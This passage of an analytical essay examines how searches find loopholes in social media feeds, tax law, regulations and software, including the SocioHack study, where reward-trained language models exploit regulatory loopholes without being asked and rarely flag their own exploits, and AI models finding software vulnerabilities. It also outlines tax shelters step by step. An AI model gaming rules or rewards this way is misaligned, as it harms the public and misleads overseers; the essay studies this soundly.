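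People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of rising hostility in American society. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that nearly reach zero. Anger and sadness changed by about four or five points on a similar scale while people were scrolling, but a survey afterwards didn't detect these changes. About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

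A longer experiment suggests that the effect doesn't keep growing, as the comparison with three years might imply. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people across Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. On average, the alternatives lowered polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The interventions differ from Piccardi's, whose participants all had a fair amount of politics in their feeds. But if a week's effect accumulated, six months should have produced a far larger one.

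### Does hostility hold attention?

Schneier's explanation requires hostile posts to raise engagement, since otherwise the system would not learn to promote them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that users were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. In Piccardi's data, however, hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, and moving them up or down the feed had no significant effect on how much people used X.

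That is only weak evidence against Schneier's claim, because the experiment could not have detected a small effect. Participants who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant. A company with 280,000 people in each group can detect, and select for, far smaller differences. Political posts also got more engagement than other posts, and about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile, so a system that promoted political posts would also promote hostile ones.

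The effect of a less divisive feed on active use seems to vary by platform. Stray's alternative rankings reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. X's engagement ranking may therefore not have maximised engagement very well, at least over six months. This weakness is common in search by small steps, which improves on the current version without finding the best one.

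### How blind is the search?

A model that predicts whether someone will reply to a post is a world model, so feeds are less blind than Miller's random strings or Thompson's genetic algorithm. But the model is very narrow. It can predict a reply without representing whether the reader is delighted or furious, or how the reader will feel about the other party in six months.

The model's knowledge of what holds users' attention comes from their past reactions. The system can exploit anger without anyone at the company having a theory of it. To that extent Schneier is right, and the deflationary reading describes the discovery well, though the discovery is just as effective.

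He is less convincing when he treats the whole outcome as if it emerged by itself. Engineers set the weights and chose engagement as the target, for the practical reason that clicks are plentiful while users rarely say what they would like to see. Users and the public may consider the result a loophole, but the system largely did what the company wanted, which was to keep people looking at advertisements.

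Companies may also have kept the target after learning what it did. Rathje and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that a Facebook research team warned the company in 2018 that its "algorithms exploit the human brain’s attraction to divisiveness". The company allegedly shut the research down. Schneier likewise says Facebook ignored its own findings. If these accounts are right, Facebook knowingly left in place an effect that a search without understanding had found.

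The ranking system was easy to leave in place because its harms are slow and hard to measure. It detects a click within seconds, while Stray and colleagues needed thousands of people and six months to find a change of 0.03 standard deviations in polarisation. Slow feedback usually protects the target of a search, but the ranking system gets its reward at once and only the evidence of harm is slow, so the delay protects the system instead.

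### The Los Angeles verdict

An American jury has now considered what two of these companies knew, in a case about addiction and mental health rather than politics. A 20-year-old woman named Kaley said using YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*).

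The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports a further $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million of it from Meta, after the jury found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Despite the headline, this was a civil case, so neither company was convicted of a crime. Meta disputed the verdict, arguing that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and Google said it would appeal. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

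The verdict does not determine the outcome of more than 1,500 similar cases, and one woman's history can't show how much harm the platforms do on average. The verdict is also weak evidence about blind search, because Kaley's complaint covered autoplay as well as recommendation algorithms, and her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll were no accident, according to The News' *‘Addictive by design’*. People had to think of infinite scroll and build it, but a recommendation system can show a particular teenager a particular video without anyone having thought of doing so. For those choices, a court would have to ask what the company knew about the system's effects when deciding to keep it running.

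## Searching tax law and regulation for loopholes

Nobody could search tax law by filing returns at random and keeping the ones that saved money. A social media feed can measure within seconds whether a post held somebody's attention, but a taxpayer who tries a new scheme may wait years for a court to decide whether it works, and may never find out, because the tax authority checks only some returns. Researchers therefore search a simulator of the law, and whoever builds it has to understand the law first.

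### Evolving a tax shelter

Schneier has asked what a learning system would find if given the entire tax code. Researchers at MIT and the MITRE Corporation had already tried something similar on a small part of the code, the rules for partnerships. According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), taxpayers underreported more than $91 billion of income a year through partnerships and similar entities between 2006 and 2009. To anticipate new schemes, the researchers built a program called STEALTH (Simulating Tax Evasion and Law Through Heuristics).

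They tested it on a known shelter, iBOB, which exploits the rules on "basis". An asset's basis is usually what its owner paid for it, and the owner pays tax on the difference between the basis and the sale price. A partnership pays no tax itself but passes its gains on to its owners. When somebody buys a share in a partnership, the partnership can choose to raise the basis of the assets behind that share to match the price. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, give this example of the shelter:

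1. Mr Jones owns 99% of two partnerships, JonesCo and FamilyTrust. JonesCo owns 99% of a third, NewCo, which owns a hotel worth $200. If NewCo sold the hotel now, Jones's share of the price would be $198 and his share of the basis $119, so he would owe tax on $79.
2. FamilyTrust buys JonesCo's share of NewCo with a promissory note for $198, which it never intends to pay. Jones's share of the hotel's basis rises to $198.
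3. NewCo sells the hotel to Mr Brown for $200. Jones's taxable gain is now zero.

Each transaction looks compliant on its own, but together they serve only to remove the tax.

STEALTH starts with random sequences of transactions and runs each one through a simulated tax system. It then recombines and mutates the better sequences, much as Thompson's genetic algorithm did with circuits. A second population evolves alongside the schemes. It consists of audit sheets, which give a weight to each kind of suspicious event. If L is the tax loss that a scheme creates and s is the total weight of the suspicious events in it, the scheme's score is

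L(1 − s),

and the audit sheet's score is the same number with a minus sign. Schemes do well if they create large losses without setting off an audit, and audit sheets do well if they catch such schemes.

Each run evolved 100 schemes for 100 generations, so it tested at most 10,000. The iBOB shelter evolved in 34% of the runs when no audit sheet could detect it, but it never spread when the sheets could. In a third experiment, Hemberg and colleagues forced every sheet to ignore one of four suspicious events. New schemes then repeatedly spread quickly, and the audit sheets slowly caught up. The researchers compare this to the behaviour of real auditors, but they had designed the experiment to produce such cycles.

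People supplied a great deal of this by hand. They wrote the tax rules as decision trees, along with checks on which transactions are possible. They chose the five people and partnerships, who owned what at the start, and the events an auditor might notice. They also wrote a grammar that limits what a scheme can contain. It allows three amounts of cash, three promissory notes, three partnership shares and one hotel, which makes ten assets and

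5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500

possible transactions. Since iBOB needs only two transactions, the search had to find a suitable pair among 6.25 million. Random guessing would rarely succeed within 10,000 attempts, so selection did some of the work, although Thompson's search had vastly more possibilities to deal with.

The researchers also inserted two more partnerships between NewCo and the hotel. STEALTH found a version of iBOB that saves tax in this longer chain and never settled on a similar-looking version that saves none. Here too, the researchers had worked out both versions in advance.

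STEALTH shows that variation and selection can assemble a tax shelter from lawful-looking steps without understanding what a shelter is. It doesn't show that the same method would find an unknown shelter, because people who already knew iBOB chose its building blocks. Hemberg and colleagues admit that they narrowed the grammar and that the search could not find good solutions otherwise. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) doubt that the approach scales, because translating even a few sections of tax law into code takes so much effort. In a recent MIT thesis, Bhattacharya (2025) still looks for iBOB, now with two language-model agents.

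### The Dutch sandwich

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) did much the same with a more famous scheme, the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich". Multinational companies used it from about 2000 to 2020 to route income from patents and other intellectual property through Ireland and the Netherlands to places with very low taxes. The researchers translated a selection of corporate and tax rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. A simulated American company could then set up subsidiaries, license its patent to them, or transfer it to one of them.

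Fratrič and colleagues used a partly random search to generate large numbers of corporate structures. They then compared structures that did the same business in the same four countries, so any difference in profit came from the choice of structure and tax rules. The profits clustered at distinct levels. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch law about low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda, an arrangement known as the Dutch sandwich.

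The program contained no description of the scheme. But the researchers chose about a dozen sources of law from all the law in force in several countries, and they included Bermuda purely as a tax haven. Someone who had never heard of the scheme would have had little reason to make those choices.

### Seventy-two simulated institutions

With a language model, most of the translation into code is unnecessary. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built a test called SocioHack to see whether training a model on rewards would lead it to find loopholes without being asked.

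SocioHack has 72 environments. For the 32 historical ones, the researchers took real regulations with known loopholes, removed the amendments that later closed the loopholes, and kept those amendments as the answer key. The subjects include drug patents, airline tickets and share trading by company insiders. The 20 synthetic environments contain loopholes that the language model GPT-5.1 planted, following ten familiar patterns such as rewarding a statistic instead of what it is supposed to measure. The 20 fictional ones set the same loopholes in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

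One round goes like this:

1. A language model, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules, its role, its task and the scoring system. In an environment about social media, for instance, it earns a point per thousand views and loses 100 points if the platform suspends the account. The instructions don't mention loopholes.
2. The model writes six plans.
3. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It matches each plan to a fixed list of actions, works out their effects from a written description of the environment, and adds up the points. Qwen sees neither the list nor the description.
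4. A plan that breaks a rule on the current list of constraints gets no reward. The others get more the higher they score within the group, with a bonus for beating the previous best.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts Qwen according to these rewards.
6. The system turns each successful loophole into a new constraint, or patch, that forbids it in later rounds.

After ten rounds, or 60 plans, a judge (also Gemini) compares the plans with the answer key. Liu and colleagues also tested three other methods with 60 plans each. In single-pass sampling, the unchanged model writes all 60 plans without feedback. Iterative prompting adds a patch after each success but does not train the model. In evolutionary prompting, a language model combines and mutates the best plans so far.

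| Method | Historical loopholes found | Synthetic | Fictional | Share of historical plans that match a real amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% | 90.85% |
| Single-pass sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% | 84.34% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% | 78.73% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% | 79.32% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning did best on the historical set. The advantage is probably real, since it is an average over 32 environments, but its size is uncertain. In a separate test on insider trading, the share of loopholes found varied between 30% and 60%, with no consistent trend, as the researchers changed one training setting.

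The figure for single-pass sampling matters more here. If every historical environment has ten amendments, as the one on airline tickets does, reinforcement learning found 196 of 320 loopholes. Single-pass sampling, which used the unchanged model without feedback, found 172, or 88% as many.

All of these methods rely on some understanding, because each starts from a model that has learned a lot about people and rules from its training text. Sixty random strings of letters would not contain one readable plan, let alone a loophole in patent law. SocioHack compares different ways of using a model's knowledge, so it can't show what a search could do without that knowledge.

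The choice of model also seems to matter at least as much as the training. Liu and colleagues trained four other open models with reinforcement learning, and these found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes, fewer than Qwen3-30B found by plain sampling.

SocioHack supports Schneier's claim that a system can find loopholes without intending to cheat. Models often refused when the researchers asked them to hack the system, but almost never when asked to score points, even though their plans also exploited loopholes. When the model was later asked to review its own discoveries, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

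### Memory of old loopholes

The researchers took the historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, and language models train on similar text. The plan for airline tickets suggests that Qwen had memorized some of them. In this plan, a traveller books a cheaper flight that continues beyond the real destination and gets off at the stopover, taking only hand luggage and not linking a frequent flyer account. The plan calls these "hidden city" tickets, which is the established name, and Qwen is unlikely to have come up with it independently. This one plan matched nine of the ten amendments.

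In the drug patent environment, the trained model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that bills still pending in 2026 would close. Liu and colleagues see this order as a sign of genuine discovery. But a model that had read about American drug prices could produce the same sequence from memory, since the pending bills are public and the oldest scandals are likely to be the most discussed.

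The fictional environments, such as a magical academy, are a better test because no news reports describe their loopholes. Single-pass sampling found 60.60% of these loopholes, a higher share than in the historical set, so the model does not need to remember a particular case to find a loophole.

A model may still recognise the ten patterns, because they came from existing literature on how people game rules. If it has read about schools removing weak pupils to raise their graduation rates, it can recognise the same trick in a setting about wizards. The planted loopholes may also be easier to find, since each environment contains little else to exploit.

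Reinforcement learning found only 52.10% of the fictional loopholes, fewer than plain sampling did. It had a clear lead only on the set where memory could have helped. Liu and colleagues suggest another reason for that lead, which is that real regulations contain many connected loopholes and training helps the model move on after finding the first. A model trained on the historical set also scored over 15 points higher on each of the other two sets than models trained directly on those sets. This suggests it had learned a general skill, but the figure comes from the best of several saved versions, chosen afterwards, which inflates the result.

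The claim of novelty is weaker. In the historical set, 12.8% of the distinct plans from reinforcement learning matched no known amendment. Liu and colleagues count these plans as novel, but they also count as errors in the last column of the table. Some may be new loopholes and others useless, and only someone who knows the law could tell which.

### Can the simulator be trusted?

Liu and colleagues checked the judge and the simulator against people. Two annotators reviewed 100 pairs of a plan and an amendment and agreed on 83, and a third settled the rest. The judge's verdict matched the final human answer on 93 of the 100. Of the seven errors, three counted a plan as a match when it only complied with the amendment, and four missed a real match.

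Pairs of annotators checked how the simulator had translated 64 plans into actions and accepted 89.8% of the translations. These results suggest that both components read text fairly well, but can't show that the simulated consequences would happen in a real patent office.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to exploit quirks of the simulator instead of loopholes in the rules. They showed it 441 pairs of plans and asked which plan in each pair would score higher. The model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and tended to choose whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that it was not exploiting the simulator's quirks.

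That inference is doubtful, because a search can exploit something without being able to predict it. Layzell's evolving circuits used radio signals in the laboratory that they had no way to predict. Training makes rewarded plans more likely whether or not the model can explain the reward.

Failure in the simulator also doesn't end the search. When an account is suspended, the model loses points and starts the next plan with a new account, whereas a doctor who loses a licence for exploiting billing rules can't run another trial. In the terms of the first section, d is zero in the simulator. When Liu and colleagues made the penalties 20 times as large, the first loophole took longer to appear, but the model still found most of the loopholes.

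### Flaws with no answer key

Finding unknown flaws in real statutes is harder. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) takes its title from computer security, where a zero-day is a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about. The paper defines a legal zero-day as a flaw that is a new discovery about how the law works, takes effect without a court case, comes from outside the legal system, causes serious disruption, and takes weeks or months to repair.

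Their main example is from Australia, where the constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that several members held a second citizenship, some of them through foreign laws they had never thought about. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government nearly lost its majority, and the crisis lasted about 18 months. It began because people noticed what the existing law required.

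To test whether AI systems could find such flaws, Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant some in real legislation. A lawyer might slightly narrow a definition. The new definition still looks sensible, but an offence elsewhere in the act no longer covers the conduct it was meant to prohibit. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The models received the original and altered text and had to identify the serious problem.

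The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 10.00% of the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 6.67%, and the other four solved between 1.85% and 5.19%. The 95% interval for every model includes zero, so the ranking means little. Sadler and Sherburn say human experts would do much better, but they don't report testing any.

These scores are far below SocioHack's 61% partly because the tasks differ. SocioHack gives a model 60 attempts, tells it what earns points, and counts a loophole as found if any plan matches it. The legal puzzles accept one answer, and finding it means tracing a definition through a long statute. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle and tries 60 times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one correct answer would be

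1 − 0.9^60 = 99.8%.

The 60 answers are not independent, since some puzzles may be beyond the model altogether. Even so, the model might well produce the right answer among them. The researchers can check answers about a planted flaw against the lawyer's explanation, but somebody has to investigate every candidate when the flaw is unknown.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote up 36 real tax shelters. Writing up each one took at least nine hours of expert time, in a field where many experts charge over $1,000 an hour. They then gave two models the relevant law, the client's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 strategies that an expert judged workable, and Claude 3.5 produced seven.

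One of the 11 was apparently new. It uses a common trust fund, an investment pool whose gains and losses belong to its participants. The fund buys a pair of contracts, one of which must gain what the other loses. It sells the losing contract while the client owns most of the fund, so most of the loss goes to the client. The other participants then put in more money, and the fund sells the winning contract, so most of the gain goes to them.

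The expert gave this strategy the top grade, but TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) reports that the discoverers of what seems to be the same strategy consider it "probably a loser in court". Even expensive expert feedback is only a substitute for testing a strategy in court.

Language models are a much poorer substitute. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each of 36 shelters so that it would definitely fail, o3 still rated 12 of them at least arguable, Gemini 2.5 rated 14 that way, and Claude 4 rated 20. The models' grades for newly generated strategies correlated only loosely with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48). A search that relied on such grades would collect many schemes that would fail in court.

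All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested 28 models in July, but on general legal work rather than on finding flaws. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 14.2% of the tasks. A tax scheme can fail because of a single missed requirement.

### Slow courts and slow repairs

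If a court takes three years to rule on a scheme, testing SocioHack's 60 plans one after another would take 180 years, and one run of STEALTH would take 30,000. Sixty taxpayers could test the 60 plans at once, but each would risk penalties, and the tax authority would learn from every case. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes a list of abusive schemes, which supplied 29 of Blair-Stanek's 36. Searching by real trials is therefore slow, expensive and visible, so blind search alone poses little danger to the law.

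Taxpayers can profit from a scheme without a ruling, though, even if the scheme is legally wrong. Blair-Stanek and colleagues explain that a disclosed scheme with a "reasonable basis" in law may avoid penalties even if it would fail in court, and many taxpayers just hope that nobody will check. But when nobody checks a return, a searcher learns almost nothing about whether the scheme would survive an audit.

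Loopholes also survive after somebody finds them because institutions are slow to close them. Schneier describes a drafting error in the 2017 US tax law that treated military death benefits as earned income, so bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Everybody agreed it was a mistake, but Congress had still not corrected it when he wrote. The authorities can be quicker. When homeowners tried to avoid a new limit on deductions by paying their 2018 property taxes in 2017, the IRS ruled before the end of that year that most of them could not. In other cases nobody acts, and the loophole gradually becomes normal practice.

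Closing one scheme may also lead to another. Hemberg and colleagues mention a tax shelter called BOSS. The authorities disallowed it and changed their audits to detect it, but the changes failed to catch its successor, "Son of BOSS".

A loophole in a widely used law is immediately available to everyone the law covers, and advisers can sell the same scheme to many clients. Schneier cites estimates that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in tax in 2017 through all kinds of schemes. With so much money at stake, a single success can pay for a very long search, including thousands of hours of lawyers' time spent on bad ideas. A tax loophole also keeps working until somebody changes the rule or its interpretation, and companies used the Dutch sandwich for about twenty years. Sellers whose algorithms learn to keep prices high, by contrast, must each maintain the arrangement against rivals.

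Legislators could search for loopholes before companies do. Liu and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to test regulations before they take effect, when closing a loophole only requires editing the draft. Somebody would have to check the results, but the people best able to do so also advise the companies looking for loopholes.

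## Language models that look for software vulnerabilities

A flaw in a program often shows up within seconds of running the program, while it may take a court to show whether a tax scheme works. Fuzzers, which test programs with random inputs, have relied on this quick feedback for decades. In heavily tested software, they have already found most of the flaws that random inputs can easily reach. The remaining flaws are a good test of what understanding adds, because a searcher that reads the code might find some that no practical number of random inputs would reveal.

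Much of the evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and first gave access to selected companies and open-source projects, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also sees such skills as a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

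### How the model searches

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe Anthropic's procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system without internet access.
2. The model ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet gets a 5.
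3. Many copies of the model start work in parallel, each on a different file, beginning with the most promising. The instructions amount to little more than a request to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and runs the program to test it. It repeats this as often as necessary.
5. An automatic detector, of the kind that fuzzers also use, shows whether an input really caused a memory error.
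6. Another copy of the model reads the resulting report and filters out trivial problems. Human experts check the most serious ones before Anthropic informs the developers.

A fuzzer has no equivalent of steps 2 and 4. The ranking predicts where flaws are likely to be, and each hypothesis predicts what the program will do with a given input. This is search with a world model, though a great many attempts still fail.

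The detector matters because a language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist, while a reproducible memory error is hard to dispute. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found with the same method, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues say they focused on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify.

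The model can also use blind search as a tool. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had access to fuzzers and debuggers when it found over 500 unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026), a report on a flaw credited to Mythos Preview, describes a crash that three separate fuzzing runs reproduced, so at least part of the work in that case was random testing.

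### The flaw that five million tests missed

A different flaw in FFmpeg, the widely used video software, shows much more clearly what reading the code can add. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table that records which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mark blocks that don't belong to any slice yet.

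Normal video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the slice numbers never come close to 65,535, the value FFmpeg uses to mark unassigned blocks. But a file can contain a frame with 65,536 slices. Numbering starts at zero, so the last slice is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats unassigned blocks as part of that slice and writes outside the memory set aside for the picture.

The mistake in FFmpeg's code dates from 2003, and a change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, as cited by PiunikaWeb (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the problem. FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for the patches.

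Coverage feedback hardly helps here, because a frame with 1,001 slices runs the same code as a frame with 1,000, so there is almost no sign of progress toward the bug. Someone who reads the code can notice that the slice counter has no upper limit but the table does, work out which number causes trouble, and confirm it with one test file.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a very similar flaw. A web page could contain a table with more than 65,535 rows, which was more than the field Firefox used for the row count could hold. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years too.

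The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe was 27 years old. It affected OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD computer that accepted ordinary internet connections. It came from two mistakes in the code that tracks which data has arrived. The first was a missing check, which was harmless on its own. The second could do damage only if a position in the data came both before one point and after a later one. This could happen because positions wrap around after reaching a maximum, like the hours on a clock. With the check missing, the code accepted a position so far away that its comparisons gave the wrong answer, and both conditions held.

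The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a computer but not control it, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working exploit from the FFmpeg flaw. Both flaws show that a mistake can go unnoticed through decades of testing and expert review, even if it is fairly easy to explain once found.

### The price of a run

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

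A single success is also weak evidence about the cost of the next one. If one of a thousand independent runs succeeds, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of success per run extends from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. At $20 a run, finding another flaw that is equally hard to spot might therefore cost anywhere from $3,600 to $800,000 on average.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. The website devtake reports that another company, depthfirst, found 21 FFmpeg flaws for about $1,000 in computing costs. That is the company's own figure, and the two searches may have found flaws of very different quality.

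In its first months, OSS-Fuzz used up to 1.5 trillion inputs per bug. A thousand runs is far fewer, even though each run contains many experiments, but a $20 run costs far more than a random input. A fuzzer is therefore likely to remain cheaper for common bugs. Reading the code is worth the money once random testing has stopped making progress, as it had on the faulty line in FFmpeg.

### The same tests with different models

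A few striking discoveries do not show how much model quality matters, since a weaker model might have made them with the same number of runs. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a pair of tests that Carlini and colleagues ran on several models.

The first test was to turn vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version of the browser. The second test used about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model got one run per entry point, and the researchers graded the worst crash it produced on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

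| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at levels 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Full control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts to produce its two Firefox exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the entry points, and neither model reached full control. Mythos Preview produced all ten of the most serious results. If all three models had been equally good, the chance of this would be (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000.

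The number of simpler crashes only a little more than doubled, while cases of full control rose from zero to ten. A better model therefore made the most difference after the crash, when a fuzzer no longer gets feedback.

The test on entry points holds the targets and the number of runs fixed, so the improvement cannot come from more attempts. It does not hold computation fixed, since a stronger model may work for longer in each run or use more computation per word. Carlini and colleagues do not give the cost of these tests for each model.

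The comparison also can't show which ability improved. Mythos Preview may predict the behaviour of code better, persist longer, or remember more of what people have written about security. When the researchers asked it to exploit old Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions. Memory of a particular flaw can't explain the ten cases of full control, because all the known flaws in those programs had been repaired, but memory of similar flaws in other programs probably helped.

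These results are weaker evidence about attacks on real users. The Firefox test used a stripped-down copy without the browser's process sandbox, which confines a successful attack to one part of the program. Full control was also rare, with ten cases in 7,000 runs, or one in 700.

*The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mozilla's collaboration with Anthropic led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox using Opus 4.6, and 271 in a later version using Mythos Preview. These figures do not compare the models alone, because Mozilla had built a much better search system in the meantime and ran it on many machines at once. Mozilla credits both the models and the system, and does not say how much computation each search used.

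*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds the same problem on a larger scale. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering partners up to $100 million in free use of its models at the time, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

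Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. The reviewers therefore see a clear jump in its ability to build exploits. They are unsure how much better it is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, and suspect that it mainly raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is.

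### Small models and isolated code

The most direct challenge to Anthropic's account came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around the model matters more than the model. He took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented, isolated the relevant code, and ran small models that anyone can download on it.

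All eight models Fort tested recognised a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found in FreeBSD, another operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, the pieces of words that models process. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked out the whole chain of mistakes, another got much of it, and a third rated the code as robust. Fort concludes that many cheap models searching everywhere will find more bugs than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

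But giving the models the right piece of code removes most of the search. Somebody who already knew the answer chose which function the models would read, and some of the prompts contained hints, such as advice to consider numbers that wrap around. Fort says his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve by themselves, but he argues that a good system narrows the search down to similar pieces of code anyway.

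AISLE's record gives some support to that reply. The company had used models from several developers to find 15 vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL and five in curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, so serious discoveries did not depend on Mythos Preview. But Fort doesn't attribute these finds to the small models in his experiment, so they aren't evidence that a cheap model is enough. A technical post on the site tosanjay describes teams whose tools found the FFmpeg flaw again after Anthropic had published it. Those results aren't evidence of that either, because the teams knew there was something to find.

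False alarms are a bigger problem for Fort's argument. After he published, a reader named Chase Brower reported that one of the small models still flagged the FreeBSD code as vulnerable after it was repaired. Fort then tested seven models on both versions of the code and added the results. The models flagged the flawed code in all 20 runs, and wrongly flagged the repaired code in 13 out of 19.

Suppose one function in 1,000 contains such a flaw, and the models flag safe functions at the same rate. For every real flaw, they would then raise

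999 × 13/19 ≈ 680

false alarms. The true number is probably lower, because a recently repaired function looks more suspicious than ordinary code. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120b, also judged the repaired code correctly every time, although it found a nonexistent hole in a simpler exercise. Still, a thousand cheap searchers are of little use to a developer who has to investigate hundreds of false reports for each true one.

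An automatic crash detector could remove most of the false alarms, but only if the model can construct an input that makes the program fail. Fort didn't test this, because he gave the models no tools and didn't let them run code.

### The view from curl and Firefox

Anthropic profits if people believe its model is uniquely powerful, while AISLE profits if they think it is replaceable. The developers who have to fix the software have less reason to favour either view.

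Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, expected a long list of problems when he received a Mythos Preview report on curl's code in May 2026. The report covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) calls the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" and says he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools.

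Curl was an unusually hard target, though. AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg acknowledges this, and says AI tools in general are far better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers.

The scan evidently missed many of curl's vulnerabilities, even though it used a strong model. Later in May, the curl team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project, and the total for the year had reached 81 by November. Outside researchers using AI tools sent in many of the reports. Some of these flaws may have been introduced after the scan, but Mozilla's claim that defenders can now find all the defects still looks premature.

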